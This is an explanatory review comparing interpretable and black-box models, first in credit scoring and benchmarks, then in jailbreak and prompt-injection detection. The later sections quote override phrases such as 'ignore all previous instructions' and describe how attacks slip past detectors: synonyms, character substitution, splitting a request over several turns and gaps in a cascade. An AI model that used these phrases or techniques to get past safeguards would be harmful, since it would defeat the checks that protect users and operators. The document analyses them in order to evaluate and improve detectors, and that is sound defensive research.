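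Lenders have used readable models since the 1960s, partly because lawyers and regulators sometimes have to approve them. In his comment on Breiman's paper, Hoadley described how his employer, the credit-scoring company Fair, Isaac (now FICO), built these models.

The raw data in his simplified example are 12 months of bills and payments. Analysts turn these 24 numbers into characteristics that mean something to a lender, such as how often in the past six months the customer was more than two months behind. They divide each characteristic into ranges and give each range a number of points. A customer's score is the sum of their points. A full product first sorts customers into perhaps ten groups with a small decision tree, then uses a separate scorecard for each group.

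Hoadley wanted to improve on this method. He had 36 characteristics available, while a typical scorecard used about 15. To his surprise, models with 27 to 36 characteristics all performed the same on the test sample, so he kept the one with 27, which had 162 weights. He then tried adding adjustments for particular groups of customers, but none helped. His scorecard slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 connection weights that a colleague had built earlier on the same data.

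Hoadley's model, which he called the Fat Scorecard, performed better than the usual thinner one, so simplicity did reduce performance here to some extent. The larger scorecard also did better on further samples from one, two and three years later. Most comparisons in machine learning don't include a test on later data, though a lender cares only about future customers.

His account gives no accuracy figures, the data were private, and he worked for a company that sold scorecards. He also says he can't claim the result would hold for every dataset. Reading the 162 weights shows how the model calculates a score, but not much about borrowers, because hardly any of the weights were statistically significant by themselves.

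### The FICO challenge

In 2018 FICO released a dataset with 23 features for a public competition. The organizers told entrants to build a black box that predicts who will default on a loan, and then to explain it. One team submitted an interpretable model instead and won a prize. Rudin and colleagues later compared seven methods on these data over ten test sets:

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
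| Two-layer additive model (interpretable) | 73.8% | 0.806 |
| Logistic regression | 73.1% | 0.801 |
| Support vector machine, curved boundary | 72.7% | 0.799 |
| Boosted trees | 72.3% | 0.789 |
| Eight-layer neural network | 72.2% | 0.792 |
| Support vector machine, straight boundary | 72.0% | 0.795 |
| Random forest | 69.7% | 0.757 |

Accuracy varied by about two points between test sets, so only the random forest's lower accuracy stands out. Rudin and colleagues also found a seven-leaf decision tree with about 72% accuracy, and an additive model that reached 72.3% by adding up a separate score for each of 11 features.

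These numbers are stronger evidence than the tie with COMPAS because the competing models are complicated and were trained on the same data. However, Rudin's worry about badly tuned baselines applies in reverse here, since people who favor interpretable models ran the black boxes and may have tuned them poorly.

### Why the scores stop at around 70%

Recidivism prediction and credit scoring use at most a few dozen columns of data that already mean something, such as age, prior arrests or months behind on payments. Experts have done much of the difficult work by choosing these columns, which raw text and images lack. The outcomes are also noisy because two people with identical records can behave differently, which limits how accurately any model can predict them.

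Suppose that a share p of the people with a certain record reoffend. The best prediction for all of them is whichever outcome is more common, so

highest possible accuracy = average of max(p, 1 − p)

Suppose half of all defendants have a long record and reoffend 70% of the time, and the other half have a short record and reoffend 35% of the time. A one-line rule that predicts reoffending only for defendants with a long record is right (70% + 65%) / 2 = 67.5% of the time. No neural network with the same information can be more accurate.

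A more complicated model might use extra information to divide the second half into people with a 25% risk and people with a 45% risk. The best prediction for both groups would still be "no", so accuracy would stay at 67.5%, but the model would rank people better and give more useful probabilities. Lin and colleagues observed something similar when they added ten facts about subjects such as education, employment and drug use to two datasets. The accuracy of their logistic regression barely changed, but its ranking improved. Models that tie on accuracy, as COMPAS and the rule list do, may therefore still differ in AUROC.

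The Rashomon-set argument leads us to expect simple models to tie with black-box models on noisy data like these, but it doesn't show how many other tabular datasets are similar.

### Does the tie hold on newer benchmarks?

In *TabArena*, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark that comes closer to answering this. They went through 1,053 datasets from earlier studies and kept 51, after removing duplicates, tables with errors and tasks whose outcome nobody would really want to predict. They also worked with the developers of many of the models so that each ran at its best. One of the 16 models is the explainable boosting machine, an additive model that learns a curve for each column and adds up the results.

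TabArena rates models on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. A random forest with default settings has 1,000 points, and

expected win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^(−rating gap / 400))

Its other measure is improvability, which *TabPFN-3* (2026) defines as the percentage by which the best method's error on a dataset is lower than the given model's, averaged over all datasets. The last column below converts improvability into a rough error for a dataset where the best method's error is 10.

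| Model, tuned and combined | Elo | Improvability | Error if the best is 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 1,532 | 8.3% | 10.9 |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 1,446 | 9.1% | 11.0 |
| Explainable boosting machine | 1,292 | 14.4% | 11.7 |
| Linear model | 919 | 30.6% | 14.4 |

The additive model should beat a default random forest on about 84% of comparisons and lose to LightGBM on about 80%. Its error is only about 7% higher than LightGBM's, so if LightGBM had an AUROC of 0.891 on some task, the additive model would have about 0.883. The additive model in the table combines many fitted versions, so a single version that someone could read comfortably might do somewhat worse.

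The best black boxes have improved a lot since then. TabPFN is a neural network trained in advance on many tables. It takes the labeled rows of a new table as input and predicts the missing labels without further training. In 2025, the version in TabArena could handle at most 10,000 training rows. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports that its strongest variant now ranks first on both larger and smaller datasets. In November 2026, *TabAbax* (2026) listed 99 methods. Another recent model, Kumo-Tabular, led with 1,957 points, while TabPFN-3.5 had 1,859 and TabPFN-3, from May, had 1,626. By the formula above, Kumo-Tabular should beat TabPFN-3 on about 87% of comparisons.

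The additive model's 1,292 points can't be compared with these ratings, because Elo depends on which models and datasets are included. For instance, TabPFN-2.6 has 1,577 points on the full leaderboard in *TabAbax* but 1,174 in another of its tables. Improvability, however, can only rise when better models are added, so the additive model's distance from the best method must now be more than 14.4%.

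So the tie doesn't hold for tables in general, and Rudin's statement that algorithms tend to perform similarly on most problems with meaningful columns now looks too strong. It may well still hold for the noisiest tasks. An average over 51 datasets can hide many ties, and TabArena doesn't overturn the results on the Florida or FICO data. The benchmark also leaves out data that change over time. Hoadley's scorecard did well on such data, and courts and lenders have to use their models on it.

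There is less evidence about small decision trees, because none of TabArena's 16 models is a single tree. The case for them still depends on results from individual datasets, such as the FICO data, where a tree with seven leaves did about as well as boosted trees.

The ratings show how much the choice of baseline matters. If a company that sells boosted trees used a linear model as its interpretable baseline, it could report, from the figures above, that its product reduces the error from 14.4 to 10.9. If it used the additive model instead, the reduction would be from 11.7 to 10.9, less than a quarter as large.

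## Jailbreak detection with word counts

Credit-scoring and recidivism models use tables of predefined features, whereas a jailbreak detector has only the text of a prompt. Two groups of researchers have tested how well word-frequency classifiers detect jailbreaks from that text. One group found that they nearly match a fine-tuned language model, while the other found that they perform clearly worse than one.

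### How a prompt gets its score

The TF-IDF weighting in a word-frequency classifier starts from the rarity of each word. The usual formula, from scikit-learn's *Feature extraction*, a page in the manual of a popular software library, is

rarity(word) = ln((1 + n) / (1 + d)) + 1

where n is the number of training prompts and d is the number of them that contain the word. The classifier multiplies this by how often the word occurs in the prompt, then scales all the values so that their squares add up to 1. The scaling keeps long prompts from getting extreme totals just because they are long.

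Suppose a classifier has learned from 9,999 prompts and now has to score "Ignore the rules". The numbers are invented.

| Word | Training prompts with it | Rarity | After scaling | Learned weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ignore | 499 | 4.00 | 0.75 | +3.0 | +2.25 |
| the | 7,999 | 1.22 | 0.23 | −0.2 | −0.05 |
| rules | 999 | 3.30 | 0.62 | +1.5 | +0.93 |

The contributions add up to 3.13. Adding the classifier's fixed starting value, here −0.8, brings the total to 2.33. Logistic regression converts this into a probability of 1 / (1 + e^(−2.33)), or 91%, that the prompt is an attack.

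"Disregard the guidelines" means the same as the previous prompt. But if neither "disregard" nor "guidelines" occurred in the training prompts, they have no columns, so scikit-learn ignores them and only "the" is left. Its scaled value rises to 1, and the total is −0.2 − 0.8 = −1.0, which corresponds to 27%. The classifier therefore rates the prompt as probably harmless. Its output is the same as for a prompt full of familiar, harmless words that also scores 27%.

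How low the score falls depends on the starting value. This value tends to be negative if the training attacks contain telltale words, because most training prompts without those words are harmless. Counting letter sequences instead of whole words helps a little, since "disregarding" shares most of its sequences with "disregard".

### Nine sources and three tests

In *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) collected 43,523 different prompts from nine public sources, 55% of them attacks. They compared word-frequency classifiers with neural networks in three tests. To test on familiar sources, they mixed prompts from all nine and split them at random. To test on held-out sources, they trained on four and tested on the other five. To test on obfuscated text, they replaced some letters with similar-looking characters (such as 3 for e), added typos and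 inserted invisible characters.

One word-frequency classifier is a linear SVM (support vector machine), which computes a weighted sum like the one above, but with the weights set to leave the widest possible gap between attacks and harmless prompts. Another is LightGBM, the boosted-tree method. Gemma-2B and DeBERTa-v3 are language models that Majhi and colleagues fine-tuned for the task. Mamba-130M is a smaller neural network that processes text one token at a time, updating an internal state after each. The first three columns of numbers are F1 scores.

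| Model | Familiar sources | Held-out sources | Obfuscated text | Cost per million requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM on words | 0.964 | 0.424 | 0.910 | $0.17 |
| LightGBM | 0.968 | 0.412 | 0.948 | $2.77 |
| Mamba-130M | 0.960 | 0.981 | 0.927 | $6.80 |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 0.963 | 0.645 | 0.684 | $7.68 |
| Gemma-2B | 0.974 | 0.795 | 0.687 | $13.54 |
| Flag everything | 0.697 | 0.985 | 0.697 | |

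Word-count classifiers appear to match black-box detectors on familiar attacks, fail on new ones and do better on disguised ones, all with a fraction of the compute. Only the result for familiar attacks holds up well.

The costs are rough estimates. Majhi and colleagues multiplied the time per request by Amazon's hourly prices without running anything on Amazon's machines. They timed the word-count models on a 32-core server but priced them as if they ran on a much smaller one. They also timed the neural networks on one prompt at a time, although graphics processors can handle many prompts together. The SVM is so much faster than Gemma (3.4 milliseconds against 48.5) that it would surely remain the cheapest. LightGBM's advantage is less certain, since it takes as long per prompt as Gemma and is cheaper only because it was priced on a cheaper machine.

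### The tie on familiar sources

All the models in the table score within 1.4 points of each other on familiar sources. By the formula for baseline strength, the SVM achieves 96% (0.267/0.277) of Gemma's gain over flagging everything.

Still, the F1 scores don't show a difference that a company might care about. LightGBM and Gemma wrongly flagged about the same number of the 2,756 harmless test prompts (68 and roughly 69). But of the 3,168 attacks, LightGBM missed 131 and Gemma missed about 92, or about 30% fewer.

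The test is also rather easy. A logistic regression that Majhi and colleagues limited to the 10 most informative words and word pairs had an F1 of 0.784, and with 100 it reached 0.896. One likely reason is that they removed only exact duplicates. In *JailBreakV*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024) built one of the nine sources partly by inserting harmful questions from a list into 78 jailbreak templates that people had shared online. Two prompts with the same template and different questions aren't exact duplicates, so one can end up in the training data and the other in the test. A classifier that learns a few phrases from each template will then do well.

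LightGBM takes little compute, but nobody can read it. Majhi and colleagues allowed it up to 2,000 trees with up to 127 leaves each. The SVM has about 15,000 features, which are single words and word pairs plus eight measurements such as the length of the prompt and the share of capital letters. A person can still read it one prompt at a time, as in the table for "Ignore the rules". In this test, the SVM was only slightly less accurate, with about 225 mistakes on 5,924 prompts compared with 199 for LightGBM. A company that reported LightGBM as its interpretable baseline would be comparing its black-box detector with another black box.

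The weights can also reveal problems with the training data. In *The Mirror Design Pattern*, Corll (2026) found that training on weakly structured data led simple classifiers for prompt injection to rely on fragments of "secret" and "password", which show only that a prompt is about something sensitive.

### Attacks without a wrapper

The SVM and LightGBM detected only about a quarter of the attacks from held-out sources. Majhi and colleagues attribute this to words missing from the training sources, the same problem as with "Disregard the guidelines". Missing words are probably part of the explanation, but the training and test sources also contain different kinds of attack.

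*Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) defines a jailbreak as text added around a harmful request, without changing the request itself, to make a model comply. This wrapper might tell the chatbot to play a character who has no rules. The classifiers learned to recognize wrappers because the four training sources consist largely of wrapped requests and ordinary prompts. They were then tested on five held-out sources that consist mostly of harmful requests without wrappers.

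A classifier could have seen many of the test questions in training, with wrappers around them. RedTeam-2K, the largest held-out source, supplies up to 2,000 of the 3,196 test attacks, and Luo and colleagues used its questions to build JailBreakV-28K, a training source. But if the wrapper's words are enough to identify an attack, training tends to give little weight to the words of the request. A request without a wrapper then contains little that raises the score.

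The five held-out sources also overlap, so they aren't five independent tests. RedTeam-2K and StrongREJECT both include requests from AdvBench, another held-out source. About 10% of StrongREJECT's prompts come from AdvBench, according to *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024).

F1 is a poor measure for this test because 97% of the prompts are attacks. Flagging everything scores 0.985, which is better than any model in the table. PromptGuard-86M, a guard model from Meta, scored 0.984 and did it by flagging every harmless prompt. Wang and colleagues recommend that researchers report how many attacks get past a guardrail together with its false positive rate and its cost. The precision figures make it possible to work out roughly how many of the 100 harmless prompts each model flagged:

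| Model | Attacks detected | Harmless prompts flagged, of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM on words | 27.0% | 7 |
| LightGBM | 26.0% | 3 |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 47.9% | 19 |
| Gemma-2B | 66.5% | 22 |
| Mamba-130M | 97.5% | 42 |

These harmless prompts are unusually difficult, so ordinary users would see fewer false alarms than the table shows. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti et al., 2024) matches each prompt to the topic of a harmful request to catch models that react to keywords. For example, it pairs a request for a fake charity's business model with a request to describe businesses that misused donations.

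The neural networks detected more attacks partly because they flagged more prompts overall. DeBERTa detected 22 percentage points more of the attacks than LightGBM, but it also flagged 16 points more of the harmless prompts. Lowering LightGBM's threshold might close much of that gap, and an AUROC would show how much. Gemma's advantage is more convincing because Gemma detected 40 points more of the attacks than LightGBM and flagged 19 points more of the harmless prompts. However, all the false positive rates are imprecise because there were only 100 harmless prompts.

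### Had Mamba seen the held-out sources?

Mamba may have scored high simply because it trained on prompts from the "held-out" sources, though Majhi and colleagues credit its grasp of the meaning of an attack. They trained it first on hate speech, toxic comments and personal data, then on jailbreaks and obfuscated jailbreaks, and they used the same version of the model in all three tests. The obfuscated prompts are altered copies of prompts in the mixed dataset, which contains all nine sources. Unless Majhi and colleagues filtered the obfuscated prompts, Mamba trained on disguised prompts from the held-out sources, and it may well have trained on the originals too.

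The scores of the other models support this suspicion. Majhi and colleagues also trained some of them on the mixed dataset and then ran the held-out test:

| Model | Trained on four sources | Trained on all nine |
|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 0.412 | 0.991 |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 0.645 | 0.969 |
| Gemma-2B | 0.795 | 0.997 |

Mamba's 0.981 is in line with the scores in the right-hand column and far above any in the left. A random split puts 70% of the prompts into training, so the training data for a model trained on the mixed dataset includes about 70% of this test word for word. Mamba's result is therefore very weak evidence of how well it detects new attacks, and the fair comparison on held-out sources is between the word-count models, DeBERTa and Gemma.

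WildGuard-7B, one of the guard models that Majhi and colleagues used without further training, scored 0.709 on familiar sources, barely better than flagging every prompt would score. On the held-out sources, it detected 83% of attacks and flagged about 40 of the harmless prompts. This makes sense if guard models are better at recognizing harmful requests than at recognizing wrappers.

Another guard model, Llama-Guard-3-1B, scored 0.000 in all three tests. Majhi and colleagues explain that it is designed to detect harmful content, while many jailbreak wrappers contain nothing harmful on the surface. That might explain the result on familiar sources, but not why the model missed every plain harmful request in the held-out test. A setup error seems more likely. Rudin worries that companies will put too little effort into interpretable baselines, but a badly configured guard model would bias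 the comparison in the baselines' favor.

### Confident mistakes in a cascade

Majhi and colleagues combined three of their classifiers in a cascade called GuardChain. A keyword filter checks each prompt first, and LightGBM scores the rest. Mamba classifies only the prompts that LightGBM gives a 35% to 65% probability of being a jailbreak. This saves money if most of LightGBM's mistakes fall in that range. A prompt like "Disregard the guidelines", with a score of 27%, would get through without reaching Mamba.

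This happened often on the held-out sources. Majhi and colleagues report that 72% of the attacks received confident "harmless" scores, but their own counts imply a lower figure. The filter and LightGBM together missed 2,307 of the 3,196 attacks (72%). Mamba later caught 397 of these, so LightGBM can't have been confident about them. At most 1,910 attacks (60%) were confident mistakes. Adding Mamba raised the cascade's detection rate from 28% to 40%, whereas Mamba alone detected 97.5% of the attacks. Passing on a wider range of scores would catch more attacks, but it would take more compute because Mamba would run more often.

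On familiar sources, the cascade had an F1 of 0.911, lower than LightGBM (0.968) or Mamba (0.960) alone. The keyword filter is the most likely cause. It classified 18% of the prompts by itself, and adding it to LightGBM without Mamba lowered F1 to 0.909. The cascade was also slower than Mamba alone, taking 33 milliseconds per prompt compared with 24. For familiar attacks, a company would do better to use the SVM by itself, which is more accurate than the cascade and takes less compute.

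### Who had trained on obfuscated text?

LightGBM scored 26 points higher than Gemma in the obfuscation test, but the two models seem to have had different training data. Majhi and colleagues list 27,641 obfuscated training prompts for the word-count models, and they also trained Mamba on obfuscated text. They appear to have trained Gemma and DeBERTa only on clean text. Every model trained on obfuscated prompts scored above 0.9, while Gemma and DeBERTa scored slightly worse than flagging every prompt would.

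The ranking reverses in a fairer comparison in an appendix, where the models had equal training. A LightGBM model that had apparently trained on clean text scored 0.346 on the obfuscated prompts, about half of Gemma's 0.687.

One would expect this from the scoring method. Each a, e, o and s in a prompt has a 30% chance of being replaced. The word "ignore" contains an o and an e, so both survive 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the time. Otherwise the word becomes "ign0re", "ignor3" or "ign0r3", and a classifier trained on clean text has no column for any of these. The altered spellings of a common word appear often enough in almost 28,000 obfuscated training prompts to get their own weights.

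The increase from 0.346 to 0.948 suggests that retraining a word-frequency classifier can enable it to detect jailbreaks that use a known disguise. It doesn't show that the classifier can detect jailbreaks whose disguise wasn't in its training data.

An attacker can also spread a request over several messages. Majhi and colleagues built 500 conversations that start with an academic question and end, in the fifth message, with an attack from the test data. LightGBM flagged all of them, usually by the second message. In 71% of the conversations, the SVM flagged only the final message, so an attacker who stopped earlier would have escaped detection. But all 500 conversations were attacks and followed fixed templates, so a classifier that flags any academic-sounding question would have done just as well. Without harmless conversations in the same style, the test can't show whether LightGBM was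 doing this.

### Why BERT won in another study

Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks*, tested similar methods and recommend BERT, an older and fairly small language model. They averaged their results over 30 random splits:

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, fine-tuned | 98.4% | 0.997 | 1.7% |
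| Extra trees on word frequencies | 96.5% | 0.986 | 4.2% |
| LightGBM on word frequencies | 94.7% | 0.987 | 6.6% |
| Logistic regression on word frequencies | 88.7% | 0.954 | 15.1% |
| Logistic regression on BERT features | 83.8% | 0.912 | 18.9% |

Extra trees combines many partly random decision trees, so it is as hard to read as LightGBM. BERT is only 1.9 points more accurate, but that means it makes fewer than half as many mistakes. The only readable model here, logistic regression on word frequencies, is almost 10 points behind. In Majhi and colleagues' test on familiar sources, the readable SVM was only 1.1 points less accurate than Gemma.

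The amount of training data may explain much of this difference. Hawkins and colleagues started with fewer than 1,500 jailbreaks, while Majhi and colleagues had 14,782 attacks in their training set alone. A word-frequency classifier has to learn the weight of each word from its training examples. BERT has already learned a great deal about English in pretraining, which helps most when examples are scarce.

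Hawkins and colleagues also added variety to the prompts by translating them into Spanish and back, then replacing some words with synonyms. A word-frequency classifier treats a word and its synonym as unrelated, whereas a language model has usually learned that they are similar.

Their data probably also contained fewer shortcuts, because nearly all of their prompts, harmless and jailbreak alike, came from a single collection. Majhi and colleagues combined sources with very different proportions of attacks, so a classifier could gain a lot just by recognizing a prompt's source.

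Finally, Hawkins and colleagues may not have tuned their logistic regression well. Majhi and colleagues' version, with 20,000 features, reached an F1 of 0.962 on familiar sources. The datasets differ, so the comparison is weak evidence, but Hawkins and colleagues' score of 88.7% is low enough to justify trying different settings. The obvious way to separate these explanations is to run both sets of models on the same data, which nobody has done.

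BERT did better than logistic regression on word frequencies only after Hawkins and colleagues had fine-tuned the whole network on jailbreaks. When they used BERT only to turn prompts into numbers and trained a logistic regression on those numbers, it did worse, as the last row of the table shows. BERT's general knowledge of language alone therefore doesn't explain its advantage.

Hawkins and colleagues also tested BERT on kinds of jailbreak removed from its training data, such as prompts that appeal to the chatbot's ethics. It detected 92% to 100% of each kind. This test was easier than the one on held-out sources, where Gemma scored 66.5%, because the new attacks still had wrappers. Words like "OpenAI", "character" and "DAN" (a persona that can "do anything now") were common in the jailbreaks, and several kinds of wrapper probably share them. A word-frequency classifier might therefore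 have done well on this test too, but they tried only BERT.

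## Prompt-injection detection on unseen datasets

In a prompt injection, an attacker writes instructions that compete with those of an application's developer or user. The injection can be direct, in the user's message, or indirect, in material that an AI agent reads while working, such as an email, a web page or the description of a calendar event. Unlike a jailbreak, an injected instruction may ask for something ordinary, such as forwarding last week's emails to a certain address, and be an attack only because of who wrote it. A detector therefore can't rely on harmful subject matter, and it may learn other features that happen to predict the label.

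### Recognizing the dataset instead of the attack

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) combines 18 public datasets containing 105,000 prompts in total, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts include jailbreaks and plainly harmful requests as well as injections. Merging two similar datasets left 17. Six of these contain only attacks and five contain only harmless text, so a classifier can label any prompt from these eleven correctly just by recognizing which dataset it came from.

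One of the attack datasets, Mosscap, consists of attempts to make a chatbot reveal a password. Every prompt in it comes with the same system message, which tells the chatbot to keep the password secret. A classifier could learn to flag that message whatever the user writes. Under a random split, the test prompts from Mosscap contain the message too, so the classifier would classify them all correctly.

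Fomin trained a separate classifier on a language model's internal features to identify which of 18 datasets a prompt came from. It was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for random guessing.

### Leaving one dataset out

Majhi and colleagues held out five sources at once in their jailbreak test. Fomin's procedure holds out each dataset in turn:

1. Set one dataset aside.
2. Train a new classifier on all the others.
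3. Score every prompt in the dataset that was set aside.
4. Repeat for each of the other datasets.
5. Pool the scores to calculate one AUROC, and calculate the accuracy on each dataset separately.

The main classifier was a linear probe on the activations of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B language model. Fomin compared this procedure with ordinary cross-validation, which mixes all the datasets, splits them into five parts and tests on each part after training on the other four.

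| Language model under the probe | AUROC, ordinary cross-validation | AUROC, each dataset held out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

For Llama, the chance that a random attack scores lower than a random harmless prompt rises from 0.4% to 8.8%. Part of this increase may come from pooling scores from 17 separately trained classifiers, because their scores may not be comparable. But accuracy on individual datasets also fell. On Mosscap, it was 99.5% when the classifier had trained on other Mosscap prompts and 79.4% when it hadn't. On SafeGuard, it fell only from 97.9% to 96.7%.

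The average gap was still 12.5 points on five datasets that contain both attacks and harmless prompts, so datasets with a single label don't explain all of it. Results on the same dataset also varied widely between language models. The Llama probe detected 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent, a dataset of instructions planted in the outputs of an agent's tools, while the probe on the smallest Qwen model detected none.

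A low score on an unseen dataset may be due to new kinds of attack rather than to the classifier having relied on shortcuts. Akhi (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3*, generated prompts from templates and fine-tuned DeBERTa to classify them. It was 100% accurate on a random split, which is unsurprising because 70% of the test prompts shared their first 50 characters with a training prompt. Akhi then tested the same setup on new documents and on three kinds of attack that were absent from training, including encoded text. Accuracy fell to 75.5%, and F1 was 77.9%, lower than the 79.5% from flagging every prompt. The classifier still caught every attack of two familiar kinds in the new documents, so most of the loss came from the new kinds of attack. Adding 24 training examples of two of the missing kinds raised the score on part of the test from 66.7% to 96.5%.

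### Which features depend on one dataset?

To look for shortcuts directly, Fomin trained a classifier on sparse features. A second network produces these by rewriting the activations as a long list of numbers, most of them zero, and people can often put a name to each one. The classifier gives every feature a weight. Fomin then measured how much of that weight survives when a dataset is missing from training:

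retention of feature j = lowest value, over all datasets i, of (weight of j without dataset i) / (weight of j with all datasets)

A feature that means the same thing in every dataset should have a retention close to 1. One feature, which was much more common in attacks than in harmless prompts, kept only 3% of its weight when the jayavibhav dataset was left out.

Fomin counted a feature as a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. By that measure, 28% of the 50 features with the largest weights were shortcuts on Llama and 44% on Gemma. These shares depend heavily on the cut-off. On Llama, the share was 14% with a cut-off of 0.3 and 56% with one of 0.7.

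Retention can also misclassify a real sign of an attack as a shortcut. Six of the 14 shortcuts on Llama depended on Mosscap, which supplies almost all the attempts to extract a password. A feature that responds to these attempts would lose weight without Mosscap, even though it detects a real attack. Retention can't distinguish this feature from one that responds to the repeated system message.

Removing all 14 features changed the AUROC by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features carried the same information. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that the 14 features cause the gap. Seven standard remedies, such as giving small datasets more weight, didn't close the gap either, and the best improved accuracy by 0.7 points. When Fomin removed the directions in the activations that best identified the dataset, accuracy on unseen datasets fell by 1.75 points, whereas removing random directions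 made almost no difference. Some of the information that identifies a dataset therefore also seems useful for detecting attacks.

Using sparse features instead of raw activations lowered the AUROC on unseen datasets from 0.912 to 0.838 for Llama. For Gemma, it raised accuracy from 68.3% to 76.2%, so sparse features do not always reduce performance.

A feature's label may not describe it accurately. For a role-play prompt that asked about dangerous chemistry, the two largest contributions came from features labeled as toxic role-play and harmful AI responses, which fit the prompt. The third largest came from a feature labeled as foreign languages and encoded text, although the prompt was in plain English.

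### How did production guard models do?

Fomin also compared the Llama probe with two of Meta's guard models, always testing the probe on datasets it hadn't trained on. Prompt Guard 2 is a small classifier for jailbreaks and injections, and Llama Guard 3 is a larger one for harmful content. For each comparison, Fomin set the probe's threshold so that its false positive rate matched the guard model's.

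| Detector | False positives | Harmful requests | Jailbreaks | Indirect injections | Password extraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 | 0.4% | 36.7% | 48.5% | 37.3% | 100% |
| Probe | 0.4% | 45.8% | 20.4% | 20.5% | 11.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3.0% | 97.4% | 28.9% | 27.4% | 15.2% |
| Probe | 3.0% | 63.9% | 55.6% | 60.4% | 54.1% |

At a 0.4% false positive rate, Prompt Guard 2 caught almost twice as many indirect attacks as the probes. The probes lead at 3%, so the paper's introduction is only partly right to report that they lead on these attacks at matched false positive rates. The lower rate is more relevant to an agent that reads a lot of harmless text, because it means 4,000 false alarms per million harmless inputs instead of 30,000.

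The comparison may also favor the guard models, because they could have trained on some of these public datasets. Fomin also tried Llama-3.1-8B itself as a judge, and the results depended heavily on the wording of its instructions. It caught 11% of indirect injections with one wording and 93% with another, but with the second it also flagged 18.9% of harmless prompts.

Fomin's results show that a random split overstates how well linear probes perform on unseen datasets. None of the detectors was a word-frequency classifier, so the results don't show whether the performance of a readable baseline would drop more or less than that of the probes.

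### A readable score for injections

*Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (Akinrele and Gowda, 2026) tested a word-frequency classifier on unseen datasets. It also introduced the Instruction Boundary Violation Score, a hand-built point score for detecting attempts to override earlier instructions. Attempts to discard existing rules add 3.6 points, text that imitates a system message adds 3.1, and requests to encode or disguise something add 2.8. Some combinations add extra points, and a prompt that merely discusses prompt injection has a point subtracted.

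For example, one prompt in the data tells the model to ignore all previous instructions and output a secret word in base64, a simple encoding. It gets 3.6 points for the override, 2.8 for the encoding and 2.0 for the combination, which anyone can add up to get the total of 8.4. But a request for help with exploiting a security flaw and hiding the evidence scores only 0.9, because it contains no override.

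Akinrele and Gowda used the score only alongside other models, so its accuracy on its own is unknown. They trained the models on 694 prompts from three sources and chose each model's threshold on 149 more. They repeated this for three splits and averaged the results. RoBERTa, like DeBERTa, is a fine-tuned language model. The table shows macro-F1, the average of the F1 for attacks and for harmless prompts. The number in brackets is the detection rate at a 1% false-positive rate.

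| Test set | Word counts | Word counts, hand-made flags and boundary score | RoBERTa | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar sources | 0.595 (28%) | 0.689 (29%) | 0.954 (55%) | 0.935 (74%) |
| Harmful requests and ordinary instructions | 0.496 (11%) | 0.588 (9%) | 0.748 (44%) | 0.753 (34%) |
| Injections and hard harmless prompts | 0.808 (23%) | 0.654 (1%) | 0.636 (11%) | 0.731 (35%) |
| Qualifire, a general injection dataset | 0.673 (4%) | 0.607 (2%) | 0.643 (10%) | 0.637 (10%) |

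The neural networks clearly did better on familiar sources and on the unseen harmful requests. But the word-frequency classifier's 60% accuracy on familiar sources looks suspiciously low, since flagging every prompt would have been right 73% of the time. Its AUROC was 0.896, so it ranked the prompts fairly well, and a badly chosen threshold must account for much of the problem. The validation data contained only 41 harmless prompts, which is very few for choosing a threshold.

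Thresholds had the opposite effect on Qualifire, where the word-count model had a higher macro-F1 than either neural network but a lower AUROC (0.743, compared with 0.840 for RoBERTa and 0.815 for DeBERTa). At a 1% false-positive rate, no model in the table detected more than about a tenth of the attacks, so all of them would be of little use to a company with a strict limit on false alarms.

### Harmless prompts that sound like attacks

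The hard harmless prompts come from NotInject, a dataset of innocent requests that contain words like "ignore" and "system". Word counts had the highest macro-F1 and AUROC (0.923, compared with 0.878 for DeBERTa), although one would expect them to fail on these prompts. Akinrele and Gowda suggest that the attacks in this test contained very distinctive wording.

DeBERTa detected more attacks at 1% false positives, but that comparison is weak. With 339 harmless prompts, a 1% limit allows only three false alarms, so the threshold depends on the scores of a few prompts. DeBERTa's detection rate also varied widely between the three splits, with a standard deviation of 19 points. At 10% false positives, word counts again did better, detecting 75% of attacks against DeBERTa's 64%.

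Here, adding a few hand-made flags for suspicious phrases lowered the word-frequency classifier's macro-F1 from 0.808 to 0.621 and its detection rate at 1% false positives from 23% to 1%. The flags respond to attack-like phrases, which the harmless prompts contain by design. The boundary score recovered only a little of this loss. It helped RoBERTa more, raising its detection rate at 1% false positives from 11% to 28%, although macro-F1 fell slightly.

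ProtectAI's injection detector, which companies can use without further training, had a macro-F1 of 0.454 on this test, where random guessing would score about 0.5. On Qualifire, the same detector scored 0.724 and had a higher AUROC than any other model in the table.

With only 694 training prompts, the word-frequency classifiers were probably at a disadvantage, as in Hawkins and colleagues' jailbreak test. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained their classifiers on about 27,000 prompts. On a test set from the same sources, a word-count classifier and a fine-tuned DeBERTa had similar F1 scores (0.966 and 0.988), but the word-count classifier flagged 5.1% of the harmless prompts, compared with 1.2% for DeBERTa.

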